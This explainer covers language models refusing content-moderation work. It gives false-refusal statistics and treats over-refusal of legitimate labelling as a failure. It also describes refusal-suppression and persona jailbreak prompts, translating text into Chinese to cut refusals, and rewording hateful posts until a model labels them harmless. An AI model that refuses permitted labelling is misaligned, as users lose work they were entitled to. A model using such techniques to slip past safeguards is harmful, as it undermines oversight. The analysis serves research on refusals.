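# Refusal-suppression and role-play prompts for classifying harmful text with language models

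## Why would a chat model decline to label harmful text?

Content moderation is the review of what people post online against a platform's rules. Much of it is text classification. *Guardians and Offenders*, a survey of research on language models and harmful content (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), defines this as assigning predefined labels to a text. For example, a moderator might label a comment as hateful or not, or a message as harassment or ordinary rudeness. Platforms long relied on human reviewers and on small classifiers that engineers trained for one job each. They now also use large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

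Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this training sometimes also makes them refuse to label a hateful comment for someone who wants to remove it from a site. A *moderation task* here means any request to label, score or rewrite text that the user supplies. A *refusal* is a response that declines the task, wholly or in part, and a *false refusal* is a refusal of a legitimate request, often because the supplied text looks dangerous. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) reports that nine models asked to rewrite hateful comments politely refused about 3% to 32% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Some users respond by forbidding the model to refuse, or by giving it a character to play.

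### Who gives these tasks to chat models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the most visible case. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take on content enforcement across its apps over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) added that the new tools run on large language models and that the company would use outside moderation firms less. According to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, language models had replaced about half of all human review requests by the middle of the year, and Meta was aiming for 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work but then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

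The stated reason for moderating with language models, as summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, is that they should cover more languages and cope better with satire and changing slang, which older classifiers struggle with. Meta claims, based on its own tests, that its systems make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. However, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays staff complaints to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up.

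A company as large as Meta can train its models on past decisions by human reviewers, as Meta has done, and this training probably removes much of the models' reluctance to handle abusive text. A small forum or university group usually can't do this. It sends its comments to a commercial model through an API, and the model has whatever tendency to refuse resulted from the vendor's training.

Researchers use chat models to label harmful text mostly because it is convenient. They can write a definition of the category into a prompt and start labelling the same day, with no training set. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo this way for their own survey, screening the titles and abstracts of 3,087 papers on harmful content and discarding 2,336 as irrelevant before anyone read a full text. Chat models can also be more accurate. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*,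 Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured an average error rate of 14% for GPT-4 on a deliberately hard set of hateful statements and replies to them, compared with 22% to 51% for dedicated hate-speech classifiers then in wide use.

### How refusal training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that stage it will continue almost anything. Refusals come later, in what von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, call post-training, and two methods do most of the work:

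- In instruction fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good answers and adjust its parameters until it produces answers like them. Some of the pairs consist of a harmful request and a polite refusal.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers to the same request. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then push the chat model towards answers that score well.

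*Optimus* (2025) outlines how Meta trained Llama-2-Chat, an older open model, for safety. Meta fine-tuned it on adversarial prompts paired with safe responses, trained a separate reward model just for safety, and used a technique called safety context distillation. In this technique, developers put a safety instruction in front of a prompt, collect the cautious answers that result, and then fine-tune the model on those answers with the instruction removed. The model therefore stays cautious even when a moderator's prompt contains nothing about safety.

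Von Recum and colleagues describe the model as learning a function that takes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's input, and returns 1 if the model should refuse and 0 otherwise. Nobody writes this function down; the model infers it from examples. The training sets of commercial models are mostly proprietary, so outsiders can't check how many of those examples pair a hateful text with a reasonable instruction.

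If there are few, the trouble is easy to see. In an ordinary harmful request the dangerous words and the dangerous purpose arrive together: someone who wants insults about a religious group names the group, uses hostile vocabulary and means harm. A model that had learned to react to the vocabulary would do nearly as well on such examples as one that had learned to recognise the purpose. Moderation tasks pull the two apart. Im and colleagues put this in notation. An input *x* consists of an instruction and a piece of content. Let *t(x)* = 1 if the content is toxic, *g(x)* = 1 if the instruction is inadmissible (a request to endorse hate, say), and *r(y)* = 1 if the output *y* is a refusal. With *M(x)* for the model's output, a false refusal is any case where

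*g(x)* = 0 and *r(M(x))* = 1.

Refusals ought to follow *g*, but in moderation tasks they seem to follow *t* at least some of the time. For almost every model that Im and colleagues tested, the texts it refused to rewrite were more toxic on average than the dataset they came from. This correlation doesn't establish why the models refused. But *Optimus* builds a toxicity classifier from Llama-2-Chat's refusals, which would provide little information about toxicity if they depended only on what the user wanted.

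Vendors' written rules don't generally require models to refuse to label harmful text. The early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, lets a model transform restricted or sensitive text that the user supplies, such as gore, according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rulebook forbids this only for sexual content involving minors.

### Use and mention

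Philosophers of language have long distinguished between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" *uses* the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" *mentions* the word to say something about it. Gligorić and colleagues, who give these examples, extend the distinction to quotation, where a person who repeats a hateful claim to rebut it mentions the claim without making it. Journalists often mention hateful language, as do court filings and people describing abuse they received. A moderator who pastes a commenter's insult under a question is likewise mentioning the insult that the commenter used.

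Language models sometimes mistake the mention of a harmful statement for its use. Gligorić and colleagues tested them on counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false statements. Such replies tend to repeat some of the statement's wording (the longest shared run of words averaged 3.4 across 1,826 pairs). GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech, give or take about nine points, and in 23% of the replies to misinformation. These errors carried over into moderation labels. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the harmless replies as hateful or as misinformation when it had misjudged use and mention, compared with 4.5% when it had judged correctly.

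Those rates are out of date, since GPT-4 is a 2023 model. They also measure wrong labels, so applying them to refusals is an inference, though a natural one. A model that mistakes a quoted insult for the view of the person quoting it may well mistake a pasted comment for the moderator's own speech, or for something the moderator wants more of. A bare prompt can't prevent this because it doesn't say who is asking or why. Im and colleagues, for example, used no system prompt and only a one-sentence instruction to detoxify the text and keep its meaning.

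### One comment, four outcomes

Suppose someone comments "You are a worthless idiot and nobody wants you here" under a stranger's holiday photo. A moderator's program sends the comment to a chat model with the question "toxic or non-toxic?" and waits for a one-word answer.

| Outcome | What comes back | What the program can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The word "toxic" | Record it |
| Label with a lecture | The word "toxic", then some remarks about respectful communication | Record it, if the program searches the text for a label; fail, if it accepts only a single word |
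| Refusal | A polite sentence declining to engage with abusive language | Record nothing, or record "toxic" by accident because the apology contains the word |
| Blocked call | An error code or a stop marker, with little or no text | Record nothing |

Im and colleagues count a lecture attached to an answer as a partial refusal and include it in their refusal rates. This makes sense for their task because a lecture spoils a rewritten comment. When the task is to label text as toxic or non-toxic, the lecture hardly matters as long as the program can find the label. Refusal rates from rewriting and labelling studies are therefore not directly comparable.

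### Three causes of a missing label

A label can be missing for several reasons, which need different fixes. The model may have refused, a provider filter may have stopped the call, or the model may have answered in a form that the program can't read.

A *provider filter* is a separate system that blocks text entering or leaving the model. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the one on Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models. Classifiers check both the prompt and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade what they find as safe, low, medium or high. A prompt at a filtered level produces an HTTP 400 error. If the answer is filtered, the response carries the marker "content_filter" instead of the usual end-of-answer marker. Microsoft's hate category covers attacks on people over traits such as race or religion, as well as harassment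 and bullying, so the holiday-photo comment could qualify. The definition applies regardless of why someone sent the text. If the filter is down, the call goes through unfiltered, so the same comment can be blocked one day and labeled the next.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a similar layer. Its *Handle streaming refusals* confusingly uses the word "refusal" both when a classifier cuts off a response and when the model itself writes that it won't help. The model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. The classifier's arrives with a "refusal" stop marker on a response that otherwise counts as successful (HTTP 200), and in a batch job it appears among the succeeded results, so a moderator who watches only the error rate will miss it. If a program feeds comments one after another into a single conversation, every turn after such a stop also fails until the program resets the context.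 Anthropic suggests retrying on a different Claude model, which is sensible for a chatbot but means that in a labelling project some labels, quite possibly those on the nastiest comments, come from a different model than the rest.

The model may also make a format error, such as answering "somewhat toxic" when the program accepts only two labels, or writing a paragraph that never chooses one. An *invalid response* is any output from which no label can be read, whether because of a refusal or a format error.

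The cause of a refusal is hard to identify from outside the system. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) gave 497 memes to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked whether each was hateful. Ten answers failed to parse and 144 were refusals, so almost a third of the memes got no label. They attribute the refusals to two separate filters, one for images and one for text. To test this, they sent each refused image again without its caption. They attributed the original refusal to the image if the model refused again and to the text if it answered, which gave 72 refusals for each. But the refusals were apologies in plain prose, and a refusal by the model itself looks the same, so their wording doesn't show that a filter was responsible. The test would also have counted a meme refused for the combination of picture and caption as a text refusal.

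The paper recodes refusals as "hateful", which can distort its results. Its table of right and wrong answers supposedly excludes refusals, but it adds up to 487 memes, when only 343 got a real label. If all 144 refusals were counted as "hateful", they make up two thirds of the 217 memes in that column, and much of the model's apparent tendency to flag harmless memes comes from refusals.

Automated counts of refusals can also be wrong. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of how safety training affects cultural knowledge, searched outputs for stock refusal phrases and then had a small language model judge the full text. The judge identified 218,901 refusals, but a later check across 26 models flagged 36.5% of them as probably not refusals. Off-topic rambling by small models was a large part of the problem.

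### Why a moderator might reach for a jailbreak

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model do something its safety training taught it to decline. *Refusal suppression* instructs the model not to refuse, apologise or use words typical of refusals. A *persona prompt* tells the model to answer as a given character, profession or kind of person, such as an experienced content moderator or an *unrestricted character*, a persona defined as having no rules or ethics.

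Moderators have legitimate reasons to try these prompts, although people usually associate them with misuse. When a model declines to label a comment, a person has to read it. If the unlabelled comments are dropped instead, and they are the most abusive ones, any estimate of how much abuse a site contains will be too low. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was starting to use AI to measure how common violating content is. A line forbidding apologies is easy to add, and a professional persona can look like ordinary context that explains who is asking.

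Such a line can only affect the model, however. A provider's filter runs outside the model and does not follow instructions in the prompt. Microsoft also offers an optional classifier for what it calls user prompt attacks, a category that explicitly includes "intricate roleplay". When that classifier is on, a persona added to obtain a label may instead cause the call to fail.

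## How often do models refuse moderation tasks, and on which texts?

Measured refusal rates on moderation tasks range from zero to more than 40%. Much of this variation comes from differences in the task and in what researchers counted as a refusal, so one study's rate is a poor predictor of the rate in another project.

Few refusal rates have been published for 2025 and 2026 models on tasks that involve only labelling. GPT-4o mini refused 29% of the memes in Selvanayagam and Kurti's study, but it is a 2024 model and the memes were pictures with captions. Most of the evidence on text comes from related tasks, such as rewriting hateful comments, editing posts and writing replies to hate speech.

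### Rewriting hateful comments

Im and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and seven open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, the newest from 2025. The comments came from three English datasets: Davidson (about 20,000 comments), ParaDetox (15,000) and HateXplain (12,000). They first removed everything marked neutral or normal, so each model saw only toxic text with a legitimate instruction, and every refusal counted as a false refusal.

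Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% (Qwen 3 30B) to 16.9% (Mistral) on Davidson, and from 3.7% (Mixtral) to 20.1% (Gemma 3 27B) on ParaDetox. Models refused most often on HateXplain, where Mistral refused 26.4% of the time and Mixtral 32.5%. Mixtral had the lowest rate on ParaDetox but the highest on HateXplain, so a moderator can't rely on a single published ranking to pick a compliant model. Larger models did not consistently refuse less.

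These rates are probably higher than a labelling project would see, for two reasons. The model had to rewrite attacks politely, whereas a labelling model only has to write "hateful". Some comments may also have no acceptable polite version. For example, a demand to expel a religious group remains one however politely it is worded, but refusing to write it counts as a false refusal here.

The other reason is that the rates include moralising answers, which would often still contain a usable label in a labelling task. Moralising is also hard to count consistently. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two human annotators agreed on 97% of full refusals but only 49% of partial ones.

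### Which comments the models refused

Within each dataset, the models mostly refused the more toxic comments, but toxicity doesn't explain the differences between datasets. HateXplain drew more refusals than Davidson, even though the HateXplain comments that GPT-4o mini refused had an average toxicity score of 0.72, below the 0.84 average for all of Davidson. Im and colleagues suggest this is because HateXplain comments mention social groups far more often.

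To see which groups mattered, they had another language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, tag each comment with the kinds of identity it targeted. They then calculated a *bias ratio* for each kind of target:

bias ratio = (target's share of the refusals) / (target's share of the dataset)

A ratio above 1 means that the target turns up among refusals more often than its share of the data would predict. These are the averages across the nine models and three datasets:

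| Target of the comment | Mean bias ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Socioeconomic class, culture, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity | 1.16 to 1.30 |
| Ability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

The ratio is easier to interpret after some rearranging, because it equals the refusal rate for that target divided by the overall refusal rate. If a model refuses 12% of all comments, a ratio of 1.63 implies that it refuses about 20% of those about nationality, and 0.81 implies about 10% of those about gender and sex. (This is approximate, since one comment can have several tags.)

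The ratios for nationality, religion and political ideology were above 1 for all nine models, and the ratio for gender and sex was below 1 for all nine. The ratio for sexual orientation varied much more, from 0.70 for Mixtral to 1.43 for GPT-4o mini. These ratios don't adjust for toxicity, so if the comments about nationality were also the most toxic, that would explain some of the apparent sensitivity to nationality.

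Sentence length and grammatical complexity made little difference. Im and colleagues also conclude that swear words matter less than overall toxicity, because only about 20% of the refused HateXplain comments contained one, versus roughly 50% for Davidson and 60% for ParaDetox. But those figures can't settle the question without the share of all comments in each dataset that contain swearing. If 30% of all ParaDetox comments contained a swear word, 60% among the refused comments would indicate a strong effect, and if 80% did, swearing would seem to make refusal less likely.

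### Other languages, and translation as a remedy

Im and colleagues also tested five of the models on hateful text in French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. Refusal rates were lower than in English for most of these languages. The exception was Spanish, where Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the comments, a higher rate than any model reached in English. GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese comments. Each language had its own dataset, so the differences could come from the language, the comments or both. Political ideology was the most over-represented target in every language except German, where it was race and ethnicity.

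Because the refusal rate was low for Chinese text, one workaround is to translate an English comment into Chinese with a translation model, have GPT-4o mini detoxify it, and translate the result back into English. On HateXplain, this cut GPT-4o mini's refusal rate from 11.78% to 1.09%.

This large drop may not be an improvement. Im and colleagues think models refuse less in Chinese because they are worse at detecting toxic Chinese text, not because they understand the task better. A model that partly misses a comment's toxicity can still rewrite the comment, but may leave some of the hate in. The toxicity scores reported for this experiment don't rule that out, because they cover the comments the model still refused, not the ones it rewrote. The problem looks worse for labelling, because a model that misses toxicity will give more answers, and more of them will wrongly be "not hateful".

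### Editing posts and answering hate speech

Refusals are much rarer in studies where most of the text is milder. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to polish tweets about contested topics such as abortion and feminism. Eight refused less than 2% of the time, including OpenAI's recent commercial model gpt-5.6-luna, at 0.45%. The ninth, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, refused 8.89% of the time. When asked to turn one-sentence arguments from the web into posts, none of the models refused more than 1.11% of the time.

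Both this study and Im's tested Gemma 3 27B, which refused 0.84% of the tweets here and 20.1% of the ParaDetox comments in Im's. Part of the gap arises because Tsirtsis and colleagues did not count an answer as a refusal if it could plausibly be a social media post, even a moralising one. They did count empty or garbled output as refusals, so the figure for gpt-oss-20b may include some format errors.

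The difference in texts probably explains more. Every comment in Im's datasets was toxic, while only some of these tweets were offensive, and Tsirtsis and colleagues link the refusals to the offensive ones. The average refusal rate over all tweets can be low even when the rate is high on the tweets a moderator cares about. If 5% of the tweets were offensive and all of gpt-5.6-luna's refusals were on those tweets, its overall rate of 0.45% would mean that it refused 9% of the offensive tweets.

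In one study, models almost never refused to write replies to hate speech. Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025), in *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, asked three models to answer about 5,000 hateful statements from one dataset and 2,000 tweets from another, many of them attacking women or immigrants. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B never refused. Cohere's Command R7B refused about 18 of the tweets (0.9%), typically ones with explicit sexual insults. That fell to one or two when the prompt gave it the role of a charity worker. The researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have missed refusals with unusual wording. They also noticed that Command R7B sometimes answered as the person being insulted, which is not a refusal but is not a useful reply to hate speech.

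A reply that condemns hate speech is close to what a safety-trained model would write anyway, which may be why this task causes so little trouble. GPT-4o mini shows how much the task and the material can matter:

| Task given to GPT-4o mini | Source | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Write a reply to a hateful post | Ngueajio and colleagues | 0% |
| Rewrite a hateful Chinese comment | Im and colleagues | 0.44% |
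| Rewrite a hateful English comment (HateXplain) | Im and colleagues | 11.78% |
| Decide whether a meme is hateful | Selvanayagam and Kurti | 29% |

The last row is the only labelling task, and it doesn't fit the idea that labelling is easier than rewriting. Images may be the reason, since half of those refusals persisted after the researchers removed the caption. For text, the editing results suggest that a current commercial model will refuse very few ordinary comments. How often it refuses to label the worst comments is still unknown.

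### Refusal rates change over time

A refusal rate can also go out of date while a project is still running. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, which asks models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. Using the same pages each time makes changes in a model's behaviour visible, although repeating an encyclopaedia isn't a moderation task. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

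Refusal rates for some topics changed quickly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20% of them. These changes look large partly because each group of pages is small, and the abortion rise came from only two pages. OpenAI had announced no change to its abortion policy, and Dai and colleagues could only speculate about the cause.

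They then checked whether such changes might be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In 100 repeat runs, GPT-4.1 always refused "History of abortion" and never refused a control page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 runs, although it had not refused that page in the regular monitoring. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 repeated 5.55% of the pages at some times and refused them at others, compared with 1.99% for GPT-5 and less than 0.3% for DeepSeek's model. A single run can therefore be misleading about whether a model will process a borderline text.

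Models' explanations for refusing are not much help. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals. It gave that reason when it refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer pages more than 380 times in the data collected up to early September 2025.

A moderator who tracks abuse from month to month may mistake a change in the model for a change in users' behavior. If the model starts refusing more of the hateful posts in September, and the program discards refusals, the site will appear to have become less abusive.

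### When a judge gives no score

The same problem affects researchers who use a *judge*, a language model that scores another model's output. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe an example from October 2026. They were testing a small Brazilian Portuguese model and several competitors on a benchmark in which Claude scores each answer from 1 to 10. Claude returned no score for two of the six questions in the safety category, regardless of which model wrote the answer or what it said.

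The scoring program averaged the remaining four questions and reported the result as usual. The researchers checked their records and found the same gap in all eight of their earlier sets of results from this benchmark. They attribute it to the safety layer in Anthropic's API because each missing score came with the "refusal" stop marker, which suggests a provider filter rather than a refusal by the model.

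In this case, every model lost the same two questions, so the comparison between models stayed fair but became weaker. The best two safety averages, 9.75 and 9.00, are based on four questions each, too few to separate them. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored questions beside each average and recommend that other researchers report how often the judge declined.

Researchers commonly drop items that the model fails to score. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces unsafe model behaviour back to training data, used a small Qwen model to score every training document for safety from 0 to 5. It excluded any score that its program couldn't read. It also forced the model to answer in a fixed format, which should keep unreadable scores rare. Excluding them does no harm if they are few or random, but if they fall mainly on the most unsafe documents, the training set will look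 safer than it is.

### What refusals do to the results

In moderation tasks, models refuse toxic text more often than mild text, and they refuse more often for some targets than for others. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of models that infer people's demographic group from their names, uses the term "informative refusal" for refusals related to what is being measured. It also points out that benchmarks for such classifiers usually exclude refusals when calculating accuracy.

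Suppose a site has 1,000 posts, of which 100 are hateful. A model refuses to label 20% of the hateful posts and 2% of the rest, which makes 20 hateful posts and 18 harmless ones, and it labels the other 962 correctly. The moderator's conclusions depend on how the 38 refusals are counted. In the table below, *recall* is the share of hateful posts that end up labelled "hateful", and *precision* is the share of posts labelled "hateful" that are hateful.

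| Treatment of the 38 refusals | Posts labelled hateful | Measured prevalence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80 of 962 | 8.3% | 100% of labelled posts, 80% of all posts | 100% |
| Count them as "not hateful" | 80 of 1,000 | 8.0% | 80% | 100% |
| Count them as "hateful" | 118 of 1,000 | 11.8% | 100% | 85% |

The true prevalence is 10%, and none of the three ways of handling refusals gives that figure. Dropping the refusals is the most misleading, because the classifier then gets a perfect score on the posts it labelled while missing a fifth of all hateful posts. It also makes a model that refuses the posts it would have got wrong look more accurate than one that tries to label them.

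Counting refusals as "not hateful" leaves 20 hateful posts on the site, while counting them as "hateful" removes 18 harmless ones. The second choice may be acceptable if a person reviews each removal, but it overstates how much hate there is. If the labels the model did give are correct, the true prevalence lies between the two estimates, here 8.0% and 11.8%. A researcher who can't resolve the refusals can report that range.

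The size of the error when refusals are dropped follows from a short formula. Let *h* be the refusal rate on hateful posts and *n* the refusal rate on the others. Then

measured odds of hate = true odds × (1 − *h*) / (1 − *n*).

In the example, the true odds are 100 to 900, and the correction factor is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. If *h* and *n* are equal, the factor is 1 and the estimate is right, however often the model refuses. If the model refused 2% of hateful posts and nothing else, the estimate would be 9.8% instead of the true 10%, a difference few projects would notice. If it refused 2% of the other posts and 32% of hateful ones, which is about the highest English rate in Im's study, the estimate would be 7.2%.

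Dropping refusals can distort comparisons between groups even when the overall figure is nearly right. If a model's labelling refusals followed the bias ratios that Im and colleagues found for rewriting, and its overall refusal rate were 12%, it would label about 804 of 1,000 hateful posts about nationality and 903 of 1,000 about gender. A researcher who dropped the refusals would conclude that hate over nationality was 11% rarer than hate over gender, when the two were equally common.

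A correct total doesn't prove that the labels are correct, either. If the model in the example also mislabelled 2% of the harmless posts as hateful, it would report 98 hateful posts out of 962, or 10.2%, which is almost exactly right only because the false alarms offset the refusals. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) found that Zephyr, a small open model, exactly matched the true share of hate speech in a set of tweets because its large labelling errors in both directions cancelled out.

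## Should a model ever refuse to process harmful text?

Im and colleagues counted every refusal in their study as a false refusal because every instruction they gave was legitimate. This assumes that whether a task is acceptable depends only on the instruction. On this *instruction-based view*, a model should label, translate or soften whatever text the user supplies, since the user already has it. On the opposing *content-based view*, some text is harmful enough that a model should refuse to process it, even for a harmless task.

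### The case for refusing because of the content

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, defend the content-based view and test how well nine models follow it. They start with human translators. An international association of translators requires its members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as text about weapon production. US prosecutors also won a conviction against a man named Mehanna for material support to al-Qaeda, in a case that included translating extremist books and videos into English. A chat model might translate the same material because "translate this document" is an ordinary request.

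To measure this, Chu and colleagues used an uncensored model, trained to comply with every request, to answer harmful questions. They kept the 1,357 answers flagged by OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier of harmful text. These covered ten categories: hate, harassment, threatening versions of both, three kinds of self-harm text, sexual content, violence and graphic violence. They excluded child sexual abuse material.

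They then gave each text to the models with nine tasks. Translating the text into traditional Chinese, polishing it and summarising it depend mainly on the text itself. Extending it, explaining it and writing a story based on it also draw on the model's own knowledge. In the last three tasks, the model writes posts about an invented ethnic group in the text's style, writes posts about that group on the text's topic, or suggests how to spread the text's ideas to the public.

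The Moderation API also judged the models' responses. For each task, the harmful-response rate is

(texts that led to a flagged response) / (all texts).

Of the nine tasks, translation produced flagged responses most often, at an average rate of 0.512 across the nine models. The translation rate was 0.614 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.956 for Qwen3. Averaged over all nine tasks, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 0.355, compared with 0.217 for the much older GPT-4 Turbo and 0.043 for Llama 3. Chu and colleagues conclude that newer models aren't necessarily safer.

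### What counts as a harmful response

An accurate translation of a hateful text is itself hateful, so the classifier should flag it. The translation figure therefore roughly measures how often models did what the user asked. It doesn't mean that models came up with new harmful ideas half the time. Chu and colleagues had another model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely the flagged responses stuck to the supplied text, and translations averaged 4.94. A moderator who can't read the language of a threat needs a translation, so someone who holds the instruction-based view could accept every number in the study and conclude that Llama 3 is the worst of the nine models.

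A low rate of flagged responses doesn't necessarily mean that models refused. The classifier may not flag a summary that describes a hateful post in neutral words. Hate had the fewest flagged responses of any category, at 0.88 per text out of a possible nine, compared with 4.81 for graphic violence. Refusals probably explain some of that difference, but the study doesn't report them separately. The classifier also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 81% of a sample of 600 responses.

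The table shows the average rates for some of the tasks, together with two moderation tasks that the study did not include.

| Task | What the user gains | Mean harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Label or score the text | A judgement about it | Not tested |
| Soften the text | A milder version | Not tested |
| Translate it | The same content in another language | 0.512 |
| Summarise it | The same content, shorter | 0.400 |
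| Extend it | More content of the same kind | 0.268 |
| Suggest how to spread its ideas | Help with distribution | 0.145 |
| Write posts about an invented group in its style | New posts modelled on it | 0.095 |

The last two tasks are not harmless when the text is hateful. Asking how to spread hateful ideas is asking for help spreading hate, so a model could refuse even on the instruction-based view. The rates were lowest for tasks like these and highest for tasks that mostly repeat the supplied text. This roughly matches what the instruction-based view would recommend, although some of the low rates may come from models writing harmless posts rather than refusing.

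The two views really conflict over translation. It can bring harmful material to people who couldn't otherwise read it. Chu and colleagues give the example of a model producing a French translation of a text on how to bully people. But translation software is widely available, so one chat model's refusal prevents little, and it hinders moderators, journalists and courts. The case for refusing seems strongest for text that contains usable dangerous information, such as weapon instructions. It is much weaker for insults, which are most of what a moderator needs translated.

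### Does the argument extend to labelling?

None of the study's nine tasks was labelling. If one had been, the study's measure would have found little harm, because the answer "hateful" is not itself hateful. A longer explanation can also count as harmless. Chu and colleagues print a response that describes racist slurs, with most of the letters masked, and both the human annotators and the classifier judged it harmless.

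The argument about spreading harmful material therefore doesn't apply to labels. Chu and colleagues also argue from conscience that a moral person who comes across harmful material during a task should stop and report it. But a person has to recognise the material as harmful before reporting it, and a moderation label is a kind of report. A moderator is a better human comparison than a translator, and we would not think well of a moderator who refused to read the worst posts.

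One of their own experiments supports this. They asked six models to translate the 94 texts in the hate category, and in one version told each model to first check whether the text was a violation. With this check, harmful translations fell below 5% for five of the models, and from 100% to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models' decisions to translate or refuse matched their own judgement of the text more than 93% of the time. The check only works if the model classifies harmful text instead of refusing to process it.

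The same experiment suggests that if a moderator's prompt asks for a label and then a softened version of a comment, the model may label the comment as hateful and then refuse to soften it because of that label. Sending the two requests separately should reduce that risk. Batches could cause a similar problem. GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful translations 30 percentage points less often when the input contained five different hateful texts rather than five copies of one. A batch of varied abusive comments might likewise draw more refusals than the same comments sent one at a time, though the study did not test this with labels.

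Chu and colleagues also tried screening the input before it reached the model, using the Moderation API and three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of *guard models* (models trained specifically to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe). With three of the four screens, no requests to translate the original hate texts produced harmful output, and with the other, at most 5.3% did. The Moderation API's perfect result is unsurprising, since the same tool had selected the texts. Such screens apply the content-based view to every task, because they classify the text regardless of what the model is asked to do with it. They would probably have blocked requests to label those 94 texts as well.

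The study can't show how much legitimate work a content-based rule would prevent. Chu and colleagues say no over-refusal occurred because all their texts were severe, but they accept that a model might wrongly refuse a text that merely explains a discriminatory term. They also suggest why models handle these cases badly. In a sample of 500 entries from hh-rlhf, a public dataset used in safety training, they found nothing resembling a translation task. A similar gap in commercial training data could explain why models translate propaganda and why they sometimes refuse to label an insult.

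### When moderation is a pretext

A person who wants hateful posts can claim to need them for training a filter. An honest moderator might send the same request, and the model usually can't check who is asking. If the model complies and the person is lying, it has written new hate speech for someone who intends to use it.

Someone who falsely claims to be a moderator gains much less when they ask for a label, because they already have the text and receive only one word about it. A model therefore has good reason to be careful when a supposed moderator asks for new examples of abuse, but little reason when one asks whether a comment is abusive.

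When OpenAI introduced the first draft of its Model Spec in 2024, it discussed a similar problem with shoplifting. A shopkeeper who asks which methods to watch out for is asking for information that a thief could use, and a thief could pose as a shopkeeper to get it. OpenAI treated such deception as misuse by a person, to be handled under its usage policies, rather than as bad behaviour by the model. The draft also told models to assume the best intentions by default. This approach is reasonable for shoplifting tips, which do limited damage, but less so when one successful lie could do serious harm, because suspending an account afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

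Requests to soften a harmful text are an intermediate case, because the output is new text but should be less harmful than the original. The softened version may keep the hostile idea and lose only the wording that a filter or a reader would notice, which could make it easier to publish than the original. Chu and colleagues' annotators saw models offer a more polite version of a text and then produce one that was still harmful. A model could reasonably decline to soften such a text and explain that the problem is the claim rather than its tone. But a general policy of declining would frustrate researchers who need paired examples of toxic and neutral wording.

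Some labels are unsafe to give. If someone supplies weapon instructions and asks whether they would work, answering "yes" is dangerous. Someone could also rewrite a hateful post until the model labels it harmless, then post that version on a site that a similar model moderates. The weapon question is itself a harmful instruction to the model, so the model can refuse it and still label other harmful text. The repeated rewriting is harder to stop because each request looks like ordinary moderation. A vendor could catch more of it by looking for many near-identical texts from one account than by refusing individual comments.

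### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's published rules are close to the instruction-based view. In the May 2024 draft, quoted by Virtualization Review (2024), OpenAI told models to "never refuse" to transform or analyse content the user supplied, regardless of the draft's other rules. This covered labelling, which is a form of analysis. OpenAI also told models to assume the user has the rights to the content, which addresses copyright and privacy but not harm.

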